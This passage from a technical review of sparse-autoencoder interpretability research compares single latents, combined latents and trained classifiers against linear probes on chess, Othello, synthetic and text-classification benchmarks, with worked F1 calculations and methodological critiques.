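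The small groups can also make hedging worse, because each must reconstruct x like a very narrow SAE. *Feature Hedging* reports that Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption but more hedging. Adjusting the groups' weights can improve the balance, but both problems remain.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as absorption. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word for a shared direction, such as "fruit", that replaces the separate directions for "apple", "banana" and "pear". In their model, each child is the shared direction plus α times a direction of its own. If k children are present and each active latent costs λ, there are two simple ways to represent them:

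- One latent for each child costs λk, with no reconstruction error.
- One latent for the shared direction costs λ, plus an error of α²k.

The single latent has a lower loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1), which is 0.5 for α = 0.5 and k = 2. Zhang and colleagues predict that Matryoshka training lowers this threshold to α², or 0.25 here, and their tests on synthetic data show a shift in this direction. Matryoshka SAEs may therefore have less absorption in the first-letter sense but more in this one. A low absorption rate on first letters indicates that the general latents have fewer gaps, but the SAE may still lack separate latents for the specific concepts.

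## How large is the measured gap, and does combining latents close it?

The size of the gap depends on how many latents a classifier can use. Single latents perform much worse than linear probes on board games and somewhat worse on synthetic data. A simple rule that combines several latents does much better than a single latent, and a classifier trained on many latents comes close to a linear probe but rarely beats it.

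### The best single latent for each label

Karvonen and colleagues used two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Both models received only lists of moves, not board positions. For each model, the researchers trained more than 500 SAEs on the activations after the sixth of eight layers, where linear probes can accurately identify the board position.

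Their measure for single latents is called coverage. For each label, they try every latent at ten thresholds and keep the highest F1. Coverage is the mean of these values over the L labels:

coverage = (1/L) Σₖ maxᵢ,ₜ F1(latent i at threshold t, label k)

This is a macro-F1 in which every label gets its best latent. These are the best results for piece positions:

| | Chess | Othello |
| --- | --- | --- |
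| Best latents, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Best latents, trained network | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A classifier's errors per true positive, (FP + FN)/TP, equal 2(1 − F1)/F1. This is about 2.2 errors per true positive at an F1 of 0.48, and about one error per 25 true positives at an F1 of 0.98.

The untrained network has the same structure but random weights, so its low score in chess shows that the SAEs' 0.48 comes mostly from what the model learned about the game. The Othello result is harder to interpret because its labels are more common. A full game goes from 4 discs to 64, so if the test positions are spread evenly over the game, about 34 of the 128 labels are true in an average position. Always predicting "yes" would then give a mean F1 of about 0.4, and the best latents score only about 0.1 higher. In chess, always predicting "yes" gives 0.08 at most.

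The search for the best latent favours the SAEs, so the real gap may be larger than the measured one. Karvonen and colleagues describe separate training and test games for their other measure but not for coverage, so they may have chosen latents and thresholds on the same games they scored. They also report the best of several hundred SAEs. In chess, luck probably explains little of the score, because a similar search on the untrained network reached only 0.11.

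It is also unclear whether they chose one threshold for all labels or a separate one for each. The formula allows separate thresholds, but the text describes trying each threshold and keeping the one with the best coverage. A single threshold can't give a higher score than separate ones.

### Where single latents do well

The gap varies a great deal between labels. Karvonen and colleagues also report F1 for other facts about the chess position:

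| Label or group of labels | Linear probe | Best latent | Best latent, untrained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Squares the opponent threatens (64 labels) | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
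| Piece positions (768 labels) | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

A single latent detects check perfectly, though this may be easy because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign. Although en passant is rare, another latent detects it nearly as well as a probe does, so rarity alone doesn't prevent a latent from matching a label.

The latent for having a queen scores 0.96, but this label is common, and a latent from the untrained network scores 0.93. Similarly, the best latent for "can give check" scores only 0.02 higher than one from the untrained network, and always predicting "yes" would score 0.52 at the label's prevalence of 35%. That latent may contain almost no information about whether a check is possible.

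On the untrained network, the linear probe for "can give check" has an F1 of 0.19, compared with 0.52 for the best latent. The probe's threshold is the likely reason. Karvonen and colleagues searched for the best threshold for latents but mention no such search for probes, and a weak probe misses most positives at the default threshold of 0.5. Tuning the probes' thresholds might also increase their lead on difficult labels such as forks.

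Coverage for piece positions is 0.41 in this second set of results and 0.48 in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference. With either figure, the best latents score at least 0.5 lower than the probes.

### Single latents when the true features are known

A latent may score poorly on a chess label because the model represents the board in some other way. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this problem by building the activations from 16,384 features that they chose themselves. Each feature is a direction dᵢ in a space of 768 dimensions. A program decides which features are present in an example, gives each a strength cᵢ, and adds them up:

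x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

The strength is 0 for an absent feature, and b is a constant vector. Examples contain 34 features on average. The intended prevalence ranges from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child can occur only with its parent. This arrangement leads to absorption. Features can also be correlated in other ways.

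They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each. They used a quarter as many latents as features because they expect SAEs for real language models to have too few latents as well. They matched each latent to the feature closest in direction to its decoder column, and predicted that the feature was present whenever the latent was above zero. They averaged F1 over the latents.

Matryoshka SAEs, the best type, reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes had a mean precision of 0.980, a mean recall of 0.968 and a mean F1 of 0.974. A latent with an F1 of 0.88 makes about 0.27 errors per true positive, while a probe with an F1 of 0.974 makes about 0.05.

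These means aren't directly comparable, because the SAE score is averaged over latents and the probe score over the 4,096 most common features. If three latents match the same feature, it counts three times in the SAE score, and a feature that no latent matches doesn't count at all. For example, suppose the latents match only 3,000 different features, all among the 4,096 most common, with an F1 of 0.88 each. If the unmatched features counted as 0, the SAE's average over all 4,096 would be 0.64.

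Another difference favours the probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried 499 thresholds for each probe on validation data and kept the one with the best F1, but left the latents' threshold at zero. A higher threshold might have removed some of the latents' false positives. The real gap could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.09.

Recall rose and precision fell as L0 increased from 15 to 45, the same pattern as in the first-letter study of Gemma. An SAE that can activate more latents at once misses fewer positives but produces more false positives. No value of L0 gave a nearly perfect F1 for any type of SAE.

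F1 also fell for every type of SAE when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary more from one example to the next. A weak feature is hard to tell apart from the small contributions of other features that point in slightly similar directions. Stronger correlations between features lowered F1 only slightly.

Since every label here is a true feature with its own direction, a mismatch between labels and features can't explain the gap. Having too few latents can explain some of it, because latents then tend to mix several features. Real activations may also cause problems that the synthetic data leave out, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the benchmark as a minimum test that a good SAE should pass.

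### Joining precise latents

Several latents can detect a label together even if each one misses most of the positives. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with a measure they call board reconstruction. On 1,000 games, they looked for pairs of a latent and a label in which the latent had a precision of at least 0.95. They then predicted the boards in another 1,000 games with a simple rule:

predict label k if at least one of its precise latents is active

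"Active" again means above a chosen fraction of the latent's maximum. One latent can have high precision for several labels. For example, a latent that is active only when White has both a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3 is a precise detector of each piece. Its recall for each is low because White often has one without the other. Karvonen and colleagues found many such latents, and they say this explains why board reconstruction scores much higher than coverage on piece positions.

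To see how the rule works, suppose a label has 1,000 positives. Each latent finds a random 200 of them and raises 10 false alarms, so its precision is 0.952. If the false alarms never overlap, joining m latents gives a recall of 1 − 0.8ᵐ and 10m false alarms:

| Latents joined | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 0.952 | 0.200 | 0.331 |
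| 3 | 488 | 30 | 0.942 | 0.488 | 0.643 |
| 10 | 893 | 100 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 |
| 20 | 988 | 200 | 0.832 | 0.988 | 0.903 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.714 | 1.000 | 0.833 |

Adding latents raises recall quickly at first, then more slowly, because later latents mostly fire on positives that earlier ones already detected. False positives keep accumulating, so latents that each have a precision of 0.95 can have a lower precision when combined.

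The same rule can repair absorption. If the main S latent is silent on "short", the latent for that word supplies the missing "yes".

On piece positions, the rule reached an F1 of 0.85 in chess and 0.95 in Othello, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 for linear probes. SAEs trained on the untrained networks scored 0.01 and 0.08. The SAEs therefore contain much more information about the board than their best single latents do.

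Excluding pieces on their starting squares was important for this result. Karvonen and colleagues also tested an SAE from the first layer of the chess model, where linear probes find very little information about the board. This SAE scored 0.01 with those pieces excluded and 0.52 with them included.

The rule does worse than the best single latent when a label has few precise latents. For "can give check", the rule has an F1 of 0.27, compared with 0.54 for the best latent. For forks, the scores are 0.13 and 0.38. A latent with a precision of 0.80 could be useful for such labels, but the rule excludes it because its precision is below 0.95. Lowering this threshold would include more latents but also produce more false alarms.

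### Can we subtract coverage from board reconstruction?

In chess, coverage is 0.48 and board reconstruction is 0.85. Board reconstruction gives rare piece positions much less weight because it averages F1 over boards, while coverage averages it over labels. We therefore can't conclude that combining latents raised F1 by 0.37.

Suppose there are 100 boards and 10 labels. One label holds on every board, and the other nine each hold on a single, different board. A classifier that predicts only the common label on every board has an F1 of 1 on 91 boards and 0.667 on the other nine, so its mean F1 over boards is 0.97. Its mean F1 over labels is only 0.10, because it never finds the nine rare labels.

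Measuring the benefit of joining latents would require scoring both methods with the same average on the same games. The results do allow a comparison with linear probes, although the paper gives a single probe score per game and doesn't say which average it uses.

There are two other reasons to treat the 0.85 with caution. As printed, the formula for board reconstruction picks the best of the ten thresholds separately for every board. That would require knowing the true board and would make the score too high, though the researchers may have used one threshold for all boards in practice. The second set of chess results also gives a much lower score for piece positions, 0.67, again without an explanation. With that score, the gap to linear probes is 0.31 instead of 0.13.

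Board reconstruction also uses far more labelled information than a search for one latent, because researchers have to check thousands of latents against 768 labels. The result is a supervised classifier, though a very simple one that weights every chosen latent equally.

### Training a classifier on many latents

Logistic regression can give each latent its own weight, so it can use moderately precise latents and count some latents as evidence against a label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested such classifiers on 113 yes/no datasets. The tasks included recognising spam, grammatical sentences, basketball players and headlines about Trump.

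An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector x, so they can't contain more information about a label than x does. But a few latents may already represent the right concept, so a classifier that uses them might need less training data or be less affected by wrong labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran Google's Gemma-2-9B on each text and took the layer 20 activations at the last token. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between positive and negative training examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. The competing methods used the original activations and included ordinary logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

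To avoid choosing a method by its test results, they imagined a researcher who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best ROC area on validation data. They then compared the researcher's test results with and without SAE classifiers among the options.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the first researcher chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test result was slightly worse than without SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by reducing the training set to as few as 2 examples and, separately, by varying the share of positives from 5% to 95% in both training and test data. SAEs did not improve the average in either case.

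They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation data with wrong labels is unreliable for selecting a method, so here they directly compared logistic regression on the original activations with logistic regression on 128 latents. The latents did worse on average. The main results were similar for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

The researcher with SAEs had more methods to choose from, and so was more likely to pick one that looked good only by luck. But Kantamneni and colleagues report that SAE classifiers also did worse on average in direct comparisons. They chose the SAEs and the number of latents partly from test results, which should have helped the SAEs slightly.

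The study gives us less information about rare labels than its range of class ratios might suggest. Its lowest prevalence is 5%, while many chess labels are at 1% or below. ROC area can also hide differences in precision. Suppose two classifiers both have a recall of 0.80 at a prevalence of 5%, with false-positive rates of 1% and 2%:

| False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
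| 2% | 0.68 | 0.73 |

If the two false positive rates differed by one percentage point at every level of recall, the ROC areas would differ by only 0.01. F1 can therefore differ noticeably even when the average difference in ROC area is small.

### More latents and a higher L0

The ROC area rose on almost every dataset as Kantamneni and colleagues gave the classifier more latents. SAEs with a higher L0 also did better, while the total number of latents in the SAE made little difference.

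This differs from the first-letter study, where the F1 of single latents peaked at a moderate L0. A single latent with many false positives is a poor detector, but a trained classifier can reduce its weight or correct it with other latents. The classifier cannot recover relevant information that the SAE left out. The best SAE for using single latents as detectors may therefore not be the best one for training a classifier.

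In one case, a single latent gave better answers than a trained probe. The dataset, called CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one latent was often active on sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked wrong, such as "He will can go". They asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the original labels. (An earlier check with English speakers had found 13% disagreement.)

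On the sentences with disputed labels, the latent agreed with the new judgements much more often than logistic regression did, probably because logistic regression had learned some of the errors in the original labels. But the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have been worse where the original labels were right. The researchers could also find mislabelled sentences with logistic regression, by looking at its most confident disagreements with the original labels.

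### A study with the opposite result

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that classifiers trained on latents reach a macro-F1 above 0.8 and usually beat linear probes. They focused on safety-related tasks, such as detecting toxic comments, harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's restrictions. They used the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 and SAEs with an L0 near 100.

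This study handles the text differently from the other one. It adds up each latent's activations over all the tokens, giving a total Fᵢ for latent i, then replaces that total with 1 if it is above 1 and with 0 otherwise. A logistic regression uses these values for all the latents, not just a chosen few.

| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | 113 yes/no datasets on many topics | Mainly safety-related tasks |
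| Latents used | 16 or 128 | All |
| Tokens used for latents | Last token in the main tests | All tokens |
| Tokens used for linear probes | Last token in the main tests | Last token |
| Measure | ROC area | Macro-F1 |
| Result for SAEs | No average gain | Usually better than linear probes |

The main weakness of the second comparison is that the SAE classifier uses every token while the linear probe uses only the last one. The activations at the last token can contain information about earlier tokens, but they may not include everything relevant to the label. For example, if a toxic comment contains a single insult near the beginning, the latent that detects insults still contributes to the total, but the activations at the last token may contain little information about the insult.

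In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE classifiers did slightly better than linear probes on one dataset about biological weapons. This result led Kantamneni and colleagues to investigate the problem. They say that Bricken and colleagues took the maximum over all tokens, both for each latent and for each entry of the activation vector. This works for latents, because a high value means that the latent detected something, but it works poorly for single entries of the activation vector, which usually have no meaning of their own.

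They therefore built a better linear baseline that can use all the tokens. It learns two vectors, q and v. The first determines how much attention to give each token, and the second scores the tokens:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), where aₜ = e^(q·xₜ) / Σₛ e^(q·xₛ)

If one token has a much higher value of q·x than the others, the score depends almost entirely on that token. This table shows how often the SAE classifiers had the better ROC area:

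| Comparison | SAE wins |
| --- | --- |
| Latents at the last token against baselines at the last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum of each latent over all tokens against baselines at the last token | 19.6% |
| Both sides may use either the last token or all tokens | 8.7% |

According to the text, these tests used 60 datasets, but the detailed results list 46, and the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. With so few wins, the exact rates are uncertain. But letting only the SAE use all the tokens clearly made it look better. On a hate speech dataset, the area under the ROC curve was 0.722 for the linear probe at the last token, 0.788 for the best SAE classifier and 0.812 for the new baseline.

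Unequal use of tokens probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies, but it may not explain all of it. Even when SAEs had that advantage in the first study, they won on only about a fifth of the datasets. Reading all the tokens may help more than usual for toxicity, and using all the latents instead of 128 may also help.

Turning the latents into zeros and ones is a less likely explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it made their SAE classifiers worse, but they took the maximum over tokens and used only 128 latents, so this wasn't a full replication. A latent at 0.3 on each of four tokens counts as active when the values are summed to 1.2, but not when only the maximum is used.

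### How large was the advantage?

In some of the second study's tests, latents and original activations performed almost equally well. Gallifant and colleagues compared them on toxic comments in five languages, using two 9B models, three layers, and both original and translated text. The latents had the higher macro-F1 in seven of these 12 comparisons and the original activations in four, with one tie. No difference was larger than 0.014. At layer 20 of the basic 9B model, for example, the two scores on the original text were 0.794 and 0.792.

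In another test on the same data, they report scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for latents and 0.80 to 0.85 for the original activations. They don't explain why the advantage is so much larger in this test. The 10 to 50 latents that differed most between toxic and harmless comments had a higher average score than the full set of latents, although the full set had the best individual results. They leave the disagreement with the other study to future work.

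The 0.8 figure can't be compared with the F1 scores for single latents either, because it is most likely the average of F1 for "toxic" and F1 for "not toxic". If toxic comments are rare, F1 for "toxic" alone could be close to 0.6.

### Do latents work better on new kinds of text?

A latent that represents a general concept might still work when the text changes in ways that mislead an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, using changes such as translating the text or altering names. The SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression on the original activations.

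One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, the area fell to 0.64 because the latent wasn't active on the French phrase. The label still applied to the French text, so the latent represented something narrower than the label.

They also checked whether irrelevant latents were causing the problem. A language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and they kept only the top one. This raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 on another task, both small gains compared with the loss from changing the text.

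Gallifant and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on English comments had an F1 about 15% to 20% lower on other languages than one trained on the language being tested. The English-trained classifier still worked reasonably well, so some of the latents must respond to toxic text in more than one language.

The researchers also used latents from the 2B model to predict whether a 9B model would answer a question correctly. These predictions were nearly as good as those based on the 9B model's own latents, and sometimes better. This may be because both models fail on the same questions, in which case a classifier only needs to detect difficult questions, and the 2B model need not represent anything about the 9B model. When the researchers replaced the background text supplied with the questions with misleading text, macro-F1, which had been above 0.80, fell by about 20%.
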